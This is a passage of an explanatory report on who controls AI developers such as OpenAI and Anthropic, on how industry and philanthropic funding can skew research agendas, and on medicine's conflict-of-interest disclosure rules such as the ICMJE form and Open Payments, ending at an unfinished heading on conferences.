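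OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the foundation's board from the company's. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee still makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

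OpenAI's history also shows that formal rights can be a poor guide to who controls a company. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its clear legal authority to fire Altman. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote, and no one could have predicted the result from a complete ownership table.

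In June 2026 Fortune described an OpenAI IPO as expected, but Anthropic listed first. A critic interviewed by Fortune thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure hurt its valuation. An IPO would bring far more disclosure, but it could also lead to weaker control by the foundation.

### Other developers and state-owned investors

Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders of its own because it is part of Alphabet, Google's listed parent. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, so they have a majority of the votes but a much smaller share of the economic interest. Alphabet identifies its main shareholders in its filings but discloses little about how it divides money or authority between DeepMind and the rest of Google.

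Elon Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX in early 2026. SpaceX then raised $75 billion in its IPO in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX's offering concentrated power in Musk alone, whereas Anthropic's spreads it among seven people. Anyone researching who controls xAI now has to read the filings of SpaceX, which also has rocket and satellite businesses.

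Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, listed its shares on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026 and became subject to the exchange's disclosure rules. Its earlier investors include the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, funds belonging to Chinese city governments, and a venture fund of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company.

State-owned funds have invested in American labs too. Anthropic (2025) listed GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, among the significant investors in a $13 billion funding round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. These funds often say they invest only for returns, and a small stake without a board seat gives them little formal influence. But a government may also want access to computing capacity or favorable treatment for its own AI projects, and a funding announcement doesn't reveal any side agreements.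 US officials can review foreign investments that raise security concerns, but the reviews are confidential.

### The dispute over founder control

Supporters of Anthropic's structure see investor pressure as the main threat to its mission. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by outside lawyers who helped design and draft the trust, traces the structure to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. On this view, someone must be able to turn down profitable business, and ordinary shareholders have little reason to do so. Anthropic's filing offers some evidence that the company will, since it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators. However, the second choice also saved computing power for other work, and Anthropic made both choices before it had public shareholders.

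Critics are more worried about the founders. Class A holders cannot change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote," according to the filing, so they have to trust seven people they cannot remove. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, compares this with Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the vote. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised such issues. The comparison is awkward for Anthropic's supporters because some of Meta's investors were the ones asking for more caution.

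Founder control is common in technology companies, and their investors have not obviously suffered. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, in the three years after their IPOs, technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But investors may accept weak voting rights only from companies that already look exceptional, and good returns do not show that a company kept to its mission.

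Anthropic's arrangement protects the founders from investors but does much less to hold them to the mission. Only the trust could restrain them. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker quotes, calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." A trustee who opposed the founders would also have to consider whether employees would side with the founders.

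The balance of control will shift as the founders leave, because Class F lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so even a majority of shareholders would need more than one annual election to replace all the directors they elect.

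## How funding shapes research agendas

Owners and directors decide what an AI company studies in-house. Researchers elsewhere choose their own projects, but many depend on companies or a few donors for money, data or computing power. Funders can use that dependence to change what a whole field studies, and sometimes what it concludes. Rules against research misconduct don't cover this kind of influence, because it can happen without anyone falsifying a result.

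### Steering honest research

The simplest way for a funder to shape research is to choose which questions get studied. The tobacco industry's research council supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who established that asbestos causes lung cancer. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) stresses that Hueper's work was sound. Tobacco companies valued it because it identified a cause of lung cancer other than smoking. Similarly, an AI company could fund good research on how careless users spread false information but very little on how its own product's design contributes.

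Companies can also control the data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) takes most of its examples from social media. When academics worked with Meta to study its platforms' effects on the 2020 US election, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent observer called this "independence by permission." In an earlier program, academics waited almost two years for Facebook data and learned, after publishing several papers, that it omitted nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that Meta omitted them deliberately, but the researchers had no other data to check it against.

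Access to computing can shape AI research agendas in much the same way as funding. A university group with free credits for one company's model can study that model cheaply but must pay full price to study a rival's, so it will probably publish more about the first company's model.

Technology companies' own scientists generally need company approval to publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI companies' partnerships with academics typically require it too. Even if a company never withholds approval, the requirement can discourage researchers from proposing studies the company would dislike. Researchers may also hold back a paper for fear of losing access to data. X, formerly Twitter, told some academics to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. The extent of self-censorship is unknown because nobody can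 count the studies that researchers decided not to propose.

Choices about method matter as well. In the election project, people who stayed off Meta's platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes at once, and the researchers reported no significant effect. The correction is good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta used a looser standard for benefits than for harms, since a Meta study of the platform's benefits to well-being accepted p-values below 0.1. That study dates from 2010 and the election paper from 2024. Social scientists became stricter about such tests in between, which could explain the difference.

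### Industrial selection

A sponsor can change what a field concludes by choosing which scientists to fund, even without interfering in their work. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner named this "industrial selection" in 2017. Their main example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Some researchers tested whether the drugs made heartbeats regular and found that they did. Others counted deaths and found that the drugs increased them. Drug companies funded the first group, and thousands of patients died before the danger became clear.

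Suppose a companion chatbot makes its users lonelier over time, and ten research groups are studying it. Seven groups follow users for a year, and 80% of their studies detect the harm. The other three run two-week studies, and only 20% of those detect it. At first, each group completes ten studies. The chatbot's maker then funds the three short-study groups, without conditions, and each completes 50.

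| | Studies without the sponsor | Finding harm | Studies with the sponsor | Finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven groups, one-year studies | 70 | 56 | 70 | 56 |
| Three groups, two-week studies | 30 | 6 | 150 | 30 |
| All ten groups | 100 | 62 | 220 | 86 |

The share of studies that find harm falls from 62% to 39%, although no group has changed its methods or hidden a result. A public agency can then make this worse by funding groups according to their past output. If it pays for 100 more studies this way, the short-study groups get 68 of them, and only about 39 of the 100 will find harm, compared with 62 if it divided the studies equally among the ten groups.

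*Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) describes Holman and Bruner's full model. Twenty simulated scientists choose between two treatments with true success rates of 50% and 45%. Each scientist's method shifts the success rate they observe by a random amount, and a larger spread of these shifts represents a more diverse field. Each round, the scientists test the treatment they think is better, then update their beliefs from their own and their colleagues' results. A company funds the scientists whose methods favor its product by more than a set threshold, and the funding makes them more productive.

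Even modest funding pulled the simulated field away from the better treatment, and the effect grew as methods became more diverse. This result challenges the usual view among philosophers of science that diversity protects against bias. If all ten groups in the chatbot case had run one-year studies, none would have been useful for the company to select.

Holman and Bruner also found that public funding based on productivity strengthened the bias, as in the chatbot case. The public agency could help by ignoring company-funded work when judging productivity, but only if it knew who paid for each study. In the model, the agency has that information, whereas a real agency would have to rely on disclosure.

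Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that the company in this model also knows too much, because it can see in advance which methods will favor it. In their version, with 100 scientists and 400 rounds of funding, the company must learn this from the results of the scientists it pays. It can still prevent the field from agreeing on the truth, and when methods are diverse enough, it moves the consensus to the wrong answer. Adding a second funder that chooses scientists at random weakens the effect. They therefore suggest that funders consider lotteries among proposals that pass a quality check, though they did not compare a lottery with merit-based funding.

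These models show that industrial selection could work, but they can't show how often it happens. The simulated scientists also take every result at face value, whereas real scientists can ask why two-week studies find so little harm.

A company may be able to mislead policymakers without funding any research. In simulations by Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, a company did this by publicizing only the independent studies that happened to favor it. This worked best when studies were small, because small studies more often give the wrong result by chance. Small studies also help a sponsor that runs its own research. Suppose a treatment works 55% of the time and its rival 50%. One study with 1,000 trials would almost certainly favor the better treatment. If the sponsor instead ran 1,000 studies of one trial each, the treatment would fail in about 450, and the sponsor could publish only those.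 A funding statement would warn readers about the sponsor's own studies, but not about the independent ones it publicizes, which have no sponsor to declare.

### The funding effect in medicine

The best evidence that sponsored studies favor their sponsors comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

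Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 independent studies favored a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

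Poor technique does not seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment). But these checks can miss other choices that favor a product, such as comparing it with too low a dose of a rival drug.

The review can't establish that sponsorship caused the favorable results, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. Companies may fund products that already look likely to succeed, and those would do well in a fair test. The reviewers concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favorable results, a stronger claim than their comparisons support.

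The same problem affects *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Among 409 trials with industry funding, results favored the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. Companies might share the cost of riskier trials with public funders and fund safer ones on their own.

AI research is harder to study this way. A drug trial usually compares a product with an alternative, and the result either favors the product or doesn't. Many AI papers introduce a method or a dataset and have no such result to count. Researchers have therefore mostly measured how much work companies fund, which topics it covers and how often others cite it.

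### Industry funding at AI conferences

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using funding data from Scopus, a publication database that takes funders' names mainly from papers' acknowledgments. One person classified the funders that appeared at least ten times, and software matched the rest against a list of known companies. The study counts any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit as industry, so the category is broader than the "Big Tech" of the title. It excludes NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, because Scopus did not cover it.

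The share of papers funded by industry rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers and public or nonprofit bodies about 51%, while about 40% listed no funder. The decline after 2020 may partly reflect companies publishing on their own websites instead of at conferences.

These figures are a lower bound on industry's role. Authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and may not mention free computing or model access. A paper by a company's own staff may name no funder, since a salary isn't a grant, and the study would then count it as unfunded. The data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they exclude the AI boom that followed.

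Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. The paper's headline comparison is that 12% of industry-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. The medians are a safer guide, because the paper gets these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. (A group has an h5-index of 570 if 570 of its papers from the past five years have at least 570 citations each.) The index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so the calculation favors the smallest group, which here is the industry-funded one.

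The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. The paper reports that funding therefore accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%. The correlation also doesn't show that company money makes papers more influential, since companies may choose to fund researchers who are already prominent.

The evidence for "greater insularity," also in the paper's title, is weaker. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded work at a rate 2 percentage points above the average for all three groups, but papers in the other two groups cited work from their own group at rates even further above average. Industry-funded papers did cite a slightly narrower range of subjects, with 77% of their citations going to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% and 72% for the other groups.

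They also cited slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.79 years, compared with 4.92 for papers with other funding and just over 5 for those with none. Gnewuch and colleagues worry that neglecting older work leads researchers to reinvent methods, but a gap of about three months is weak evidence of that.

### Measurements since 2022

More recent studies look at topics and sponsorship, but none repeats the count of acknowledged funding. Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, sorting them by whether the authors worked at one of five AI companies or six US universities. Company research on safety and reliability concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered what the study considered high-risk uses and problems, such as medical use, persuasion and misinformation,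 so academics neglected these subjects almost as much as companies did. Companies may also study them without publishing the results.

Like EleutherAI, the researchers have an indirect financial interest in Anthropic, one of the five companies they examined, because the Omidyar Network, which holds a stake in Anthropic, helped fund their work. The study's acknowledgments name Omidyar but don't mention the stake.

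Companies also sponsor conferences. Wang (2026), in *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, recorded 19,124 sponsorships at leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, and fewer than 20% of the companies accounted for 80% of them. Sponsorship grew enormously in machine learning and computer vision after 2015, with no comparable growth in theoretical computer science. These figures show where companies want to be seen and to recruit, but they aren't evidence that sponsors affect which papers a conference accepts.

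### The limits of open science

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that open-science rules do not stop industry influence and may even strengthen it, although many scientists hope that openness will protect research from sponsors. Under these rules, researchers publish their plans before collecting data (preregistration) and share their data and code afterward.

A company can analyze its data privately, see the answer, and only then invite academics to preregister the same study. Some journals go further than preregistration and promise to publish a study whatever it finds, if reviewers approve the plan. This is meant to keep unwelcome results from disappearing, but it can't do so if the company has already dropped the studies whose results it didn't like.

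Preregistration also failed to prevent problems in the 2020 election project. One of its papers disclosed about three dozen departures from the original plan. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content while the study was running. The papers did not mention these measures, so reviewers could not take them into account. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution.

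The same rules can count against independent researchers. Platforms often forbid them to share the data they collect, so their work looks less open than a company's. They also can't run experiments on millions of users, and journals tend to prefer large experiments to observational studies.

The argument rests on cases and doesn't measure how often companies exploit the rules. The literature behind it also comes from a small group of researchers, with O'Connor and Bruner each co-writing two of the works discussed here. But the point about looking first applies to AI, because a developer can test an unreleased model privately and then commission an outside test that it expects the model to pass. Open-science rules work better for models that anyone can download.

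Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want to ban cooperation between academics and companies, which gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps companies use academic findings. They propose that journals require independent ethics approval for companies' experiments on people, perhaps with a public register that would show how many studies go unpublished. They also want authors to declare past funding and special access to data, since technology researchers often don't disclose such ties.

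### Philanthropic money

A large foundation can steer a field's topics much as a company can. It chooses which questions to support and tends to pick researchers who already think those questions matter. Those researchers publish more, train students and become reviewers. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, could have this effect even if it never told a grantee what to write.

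There is less reason to expect a foundation to steer findings, because it has no product to defend and rarely controls the data or has the right to block publication. But a funder that believes AI could cause a catastrophe may be more willing to renew a grant for work that takes the danger seriously, and grantees may anticipate this. A donor whose wealth is in AI shares also has a financial interest in the results. That interest will matter more if Anthropic's founders give away their shares as they have pledged.

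*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) argues that political and monetary influence helped AI safety overshadow AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

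The study did not measure funding, and AI models became far more capable over the same years, which gave researchers another reason to study their dangers. The difference in harms is also partly a result of the study defining ethics research as work on harms to people and groups. A better test would be whether the topics of researchers who won safety grants diverged afterward from those of applicants who narrowly missed them. Funders would need to share their lists of rejected applicants to make this possible.

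Defenders of companies and foundations reply that these funders pay for work nobody else would fund. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines which safety research companies are likely to do, but it leaves open which other research governments or philanthropists should support. A grant probably adds something if it funds research that companies have no commercial reason to do. Strauss and colleagues' study is a plausible example, since AI companies had little reason to pay for a paper about what they neglect.

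The reply is weaker when skilled researchers are scarce, because a grant may draw them away from other questions. New research can also mislead even when it displaces nothing. In the chatbot case, the company's money took nothing from the seven groups running one-year studies. Their 56 findings of harm remained in print, but their share of all the studies fell from more than half to about a quarter.

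## How medicine discloses researchers' financial ties

Medicine has the best evidence of a funding effect and the most developed rules on disclosing researchers' financial ties. Three sets of rules can apply to the same American medical researcher. Authors tell journals about their ties, researchers on federal health grants report theirs to their universities, and drug and device companies report their payments to doctors in a public database. The first two depend on researchers' honesty and memory. The third is payer reporting, disclosure by the party that gives the money, so outsiders can use it to check what researchers declare.

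### The journals' form

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors of general medical journals, introduced detailed disclosure requirements in 2009. Its member journals require authors to fill in a common form, which many other journals also use. Authors list all support for the work since they began planning it, and other ties, such as consulting fees, shares and patents, from the past 36 months.

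Authors have to disclose ties to more than the companies whose products they studied. For example, under the instructions reproduced in ACNR's *Author Disclosure*, someone writing about the epidemiology of high blood pressure should list ties to all makers of blood-pressure drugs, even if the article mentions no drug. Authors should also list nonprofit funders whose interests the article could affect. They name each organization and can note whether it paid them or their institution, but the form has no column for the amount, so a $500 fee can look the same as a $500,000 one.

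The latest overhaul of the form followed a scandal involving José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. According to MDedge, he had left millions of dollars in company payments and ownership interests out of journal articles over several years. ProPublica and The New York Times exposed the omissions in September 2018, using the companies' own payment reports, and Baselga resigned from the hospital and from the board of the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb. ISMPP (2018), a society for medical publishing professionals, reports that some people wanted to charge such researchers with misconduct, while others thought the failing was common and doubted that it had affected the research.

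In the 2020 editorial *A Disclosure Form for Work Submitted to Medical Journals*, ICMJE proposed a new form, which it adopted in 2021. The editorial says authors may omit a tie because they disagree about what is "relevant," misunderstand the definitions or forget. Some also worry that readers will take any listed tie as a sign of wrongdoing. The new form therefore drops "potential conflicts of interest" from its title and gives authors a checklist of relationships, so they no longer have to decide which ones are conflicts.

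Enforcement is weak. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* calls deliberate omission misconduct, which is stricter than the federal definition of research misconduct. But ICMJE can't fine anyone and doesn't monitor how journals apply its recommendations. In May 2025 it stopped keeping a list of journals that claim to follow them, according to its announcements. The Association of American Medical Colleges has published a framework meant to make disclosure more uniform, but it also relies on authors to disclose accurately and adds no new enforcement.

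ICMJE (2026) updated its guidance on sponsors and data in January 2026. When academics and a company's staff write a paper together, at least one academic author should now have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. The rule addresses a problem also found in technology research, where the company may hold the only copy of the data. ICMJE also told authors not to list funders that did not contribute to the work, because that would be misleading.

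### What universities collect and judge

The current US rule, eCFR's *Promoting Objectivity in Research*, requires researchers with grants from the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), to report "significant financial interests" to their university or other employer. Researchers must report an interest in a listed company if what it paid them in the past 12 months plus the value of their shares in it is over $5,000. A professor with $3,000 in consulting fees and $2,500 in shares from the same company would have to report. For a private company, the threshold for pay is also $5,000, but shares or stock options of any value must be reported. The holdings of a spouse and dependent children also count, though mutual funds generally don't.

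The university then decides whether the interest is related to the funded research and, if so, whether it could "directly and significantly affect" the work. If it could, the university must adopt a plan to manage the conflict before it spends any of the grant, and must report the conflict to the awarding agency. If the university later discovers a conflict that a researcher failed to report, it has 120 days to review whether the research was biased.

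A university has to reveal to the public only the interests it has judged to be conflicts, and only those of senior and key researchers. It can post them online or answer written requests within five business days, and it may give values in ranges. A university that interprets "directly and significantly" narrowly will have little to publish. It has a reason to interpret the phrase that way, because finding a serious conflict could delay or complicate a grant it wants.

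The rule dates from 1995. Officials had proposed a $5,000 threshold but raised it to $10,000 after public comments, according to the notice on GovInfo. Under the 1995 version, universities had to tell the funding agency that a conflict existed and that they had dealt with it, but not how.

Pressure for a stricter rule grew in 2008, when Senator Charles Grassley's investigators reported that the psychiatrist Charles Nemeroff had failed to tell Emory University about at least $1.2 million in drug-company income. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lowered the threshold to $5,000 in 2011. Its rule, *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research*, cites allegations in the press, concern in Congress and an inspector general's report that found weaknesses in how universities handled conflicts, but it names no researchers. Some commenters objected that little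 research showed conflicts had harmed federally funded work. HHS acknowledged that the evidence was limited but replied that it did not need to wait for proof, because the rule was meant to prevent bias.

### What companies report

Grassley also co-sponsored the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act. It requires drug and medical device makers operating in the United States to report what they give to physicians and teaching hospitals. Since 2021 they have also reported payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, publishes the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments.

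The reporting thresholds are low. CMS's *Data Collection* lists them for 2026 as $13.82 for a single item and $138.13 for the year's total. A company that buys a doctor ten $13 lunches in a year can leave them out because they total $130. If it buys an eleventh, the total rises to $143 and the company must report all eleven.

For 2025, companies reported $14.67 billion in 17.07 million records, up from $13.18 billion for 2024. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* (2026) divides the 2025 total into $9.50 billion for research, $3.92 billion in general payments such as consulting fees, travel and meals, and $1.25 billion in ownership interests held by physicians or their families. The total therefore includes the value of holdings as well as money paid during the year. The records cover 667,898 physicians, 362,261 other clinicians and 1,327 teaching hospitals.

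Doctors have 45 days each spring to review their entries before CMS publishes them by June 30. They have to settle any dispute with the company, because CMS does not mediate. The agency also takes no position on which payments are conflicts of interest. A payment from January 2025 became public in June 2026, about 18 months later. Companies can ask for a longer delay in publishing payments for research on new products.

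Before yearly inflation adjustments, a company that fails to report properly faces a penalty of $1,000 to $10,000 per payment, according to eCFR's *Penalties for failure to report*. The range rises to $10,000 to $100,000 for knowing failures, with a yearly cap of $1 million. The health department raised its penalties by about 2.6% in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

These amounts are small for a large drug company, and CMS rarely imposes them. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it sent nine warning letters, completed four audits and issued no penalties, according to CMS's *Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026). It relied mostly on reminders. CMS contacted 1,211 companies, and its repeated outreach led to corrections or updates in 2,170 records. It has since decided to do fewer random audits and more audits focused on particular issues.

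### Checking declarations against payments

Before companies published payments, researchers who wanted to test authors' honesty had to compare each author's disclosures across articles. Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues (2008), in *Consistency of Financial Interest Disclosures in the Biomedical Literature*, checked whether 2,985 authors of articles on coronary stents disclosed the same interests from one article to the next. This method can't detect an author who never discloses anything, but a researcher with payment data can look up that author by name.

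Coderre-Ball and Phillips (2024), in *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research*, examined 56 studies of surgical mesh, a device that has caused serious complications in some women. They looked up all 247 US physician authors in Open Payments and added up what drug and device companies had paid each one from the year before publication through the year after. They ignored totals under $100.

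Of the 247 authors, 101 (about 40%) had received payments but declared that they had no conflict. Another 20 had received payments and made no declaration. Only 28 had received payments and declared a conflict.

The median amount received by the 121 authors with undeclared conflicts must be above $1,000, because the paper's own breakdown shows that 67 of them received more than that, including 31 who received more than $10,000. The paper gives a median of $158, which would make most of the gap trivial, but that figure probably includes authors who received nothing.

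However, the design overstates how many authors broke the rules. It counts payments from any drug or device company, including payments unrelated to mesh. It also counts payments made in the year after publication, which authors could not have declared in the paper.

Surgeons' conferences show a similar disclosure gap for much larger sums. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* (Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky, 2026) examined presentation authors at the 2023 and 2024 meetings of a US society of gastrointestinal surgeons. It found 165 who had received more than $10,000 from industry over two years, and 82 of these had disclosed nothing. One had received over $868,000. Among those who disclosed, nearly half had left out at least one company that paid them.

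Chhabra and colleagues write that all but 82 of the 683 authors they checked, or 88%, disclosed appropriately. That count includes authors who had no large payments to disclose, who were the majority. Only half of those with large payments disclosed any of them.

*Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* found much better compliance in research on drugs for inflammatory bowel disease. Of the 116 authors with relevant financial ties, 89 disclosed all their ties and 12 disclosed some.

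| Research checked | Payments counted | Authors paid | Disclosed none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic mesh studies | Over $100 in three years, from any drug or device company | 149 | 121 (81%) |
| Surgeons' meetings | Over $10,000 in two years, from any such company | 165 | 82 (50%) |
| Bowel disease drug studies | Relevant payments only | 116 | 15 (13%) |

Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from what each study counts, although the fields may also differ in how carefully authors disclose. The dispute is partly about who should decide what is relevant. Chhabra and colleagues treated "no relevant disclosures" as a failure to disclose, because they think the audience should judge relevance. A surgeon who had received $20,000 from a company with no connection to the talk might reasonably disagree. Even so, it is hard to explain the surgical figures as people forgetting to report small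 payments such as meals.

The mesh study also examined whether undeclared payments were linked to worse research. Coderre-Ball and Phillips judged that only ten of the 32 studies that called mesh safe had the evidence to support that claim. But undeclared payments were no more common in studies that called mesh safe or in those that followed patients for less time. Coderre-Ball and Phillips could not make the more important comparison, between authors with and without industry money, because only three of the 56 studies had no paid US physician among their authors.

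### What payment data misses

Open Payments has no entries for most foreign researchers or for scientists who are not clinicians. Chhabra and colleagues had to exclude 905 of the 1,588 authors in their sample because these authors were trainees, non-physicians or from other countries. If AI companies had to report on the same terms, the database would omit nearly all AI researchers, since few are physicians.

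Some other countries also have payment data. Saito, Ozaki and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pharmaceutical Company Payments and Conflict of Interest Disclosures*, used drug companies' databases in Japan and found that the companies had paid 255 of the 326 authors across six cancer treatment guidelines. About a quarter of the authors had received more than $10,000. Only the breast cancer guideline published disclosures that readers could match to individual authors.

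Money that goes through an institution is harder to trace. If a doctor asks a company to send a speaking fee to a charity, the company still has to report it under the doctor's name. But if the company donates directly to a charity or university that employs the doctor, the gift usually won't appear under the doctor's name. Payments to a teaching hospital are reported, but under the hospital's name.

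The gap in disclosure is larger for shares. The Sunshine Act exempts holdings in listed companies, so a surgeon who has bought $2 million of Pfizer stock does not appear as an owner. Options that a company grants as pay don't count as an ownership interest until the doctor exercises them. The company should report the grant as a payment, but that entry won't show how much the options have since gained, which for a start-up's adviser could be far more than any fee. The university rule is stricter on options, since it covers those in a private company from the start, but the public may never see what the researcher reported.

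The database also includes many small meals. In 2020, when the pandemic kept sales representatives out of clinics, the number of records fell by 42% while their total value fell by only 11%. A count of "doctors with industry ties" therefore combines doctors who received a single meal with doctors who earned substantial income from companies. Coderre-Ball and Phillips point to evidence that even small gifts can influence doctors, which is a reason to keep collecting data on them. But studies that use the data should report amounts as well as counts.

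Payment records can also be wrong. Atul Madan, who co-wrote the surgical study, is listed as receiving payments that probably went to someone else with the same name, and nobody has corrected the records. A mismatch between a declaration and the database is a good reason to ask the author for an explanation, but it doesn't prove that they hid anything.

### Managing a conflict

Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves other people to decide what to do about it, while managing one means removing the financial interest or limiting what the person who holds it can do. The Public Health Service rule lists public disclosure as only one of several options. A university can also appoint an independent monitor, change the research plan, take the researcher off all or part of the project, or require them to sell shares or end the relationship with the company.

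Suppose the lead tester at Larkfield, the hypothetical AI testing company, owned shares in a developer whose model Larkfield was testing. Disclosing the shares would warn readers of the report, but they could not tell whether the tester had chosen easier tests. If the tester sold the shares or moved to another project, readers would no longer need to guess whether that interest had affected the testing.

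Medical bodies often use recusal, which means keeping people out of decisions that affect their interests. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) tells editors to step aside from papers on which they have a conflict. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology allow no more than half of a treatment guideline's authors to have financial conflicts, and those authors cannot vote on recommendations about products from companies they have ties to.

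*Industry relationships among authors of U.S. Clinical Practice Guidelines in cardiology* compared these limits with payment data from 2014 to 2020. About 40% of each guideline's authors had received industry payments, and 25% had received them within two years of publication. The study concludes that the associations are meeting their goals. The payment data support this conclusion for the limit on conflicted authors, but they can't show who abstained from which votes. Because fewer than 10% of the authors received over 80% of the money, the study suggests that the associations could restrict the highest-paid authors without excluding everyone with a small tie.

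Outright bans are rarer. In 2005 NIH barred its scientists from paid consulting for drug companies, after the Los Angeles Times reported that some had received large fees. The US accreditor of doctors' continuing education generally bars employees of drug and device companies from teaching accredited courses. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that a surgeon who receives more than $161,220 a year from one company, twice the median US household income in 2023, is close enough to an employee for the society to label them as one. They acknowledge that companies seek out some of the field's most productive researchers, so a strict ban could exclude some of a conference's best speakers.

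## Industry ties among AI academics

AI has no equivalent of Open Payments, the US database of what drug and device companies pay doctors. If a company pays a computer science professor, outsiders usually find out only if the professor, the university or the company discloses it. Such ties are common, partly because companies own the computing power and data that much AI research needs, and partly because AI professors can often take well-paid company jobs while keeping their university posts.

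### How company money reaches universities

Some companies fund whole centers. In 2017 IBM committed $240 million over ten years to a joint AI laboratory with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In March 2025 OpenAI announced NextGenAI, a program offering $50 million in grants, computing funds and model access to 15 institutions, most of them universities.

Other programs support individual professors. Google's Research Scholar Program has offered early-career professors up to $60,000 each, paid to their universities as unrestricted gifts. Google cannot demand particular results in return, but a professor who hopes for another award still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Unrestricted gifts are also easy to leave out of a paper's funding disclosure because they aren't tied to a specific project.

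Many universities let professors do outside work about one day a week, and some AI professors take long leaves to work at companies or start their own. A professor might receive a salary, shares and early access to models from a company, yet list only the university as their affiliation on a paper.

### What conferences and preprint servers require

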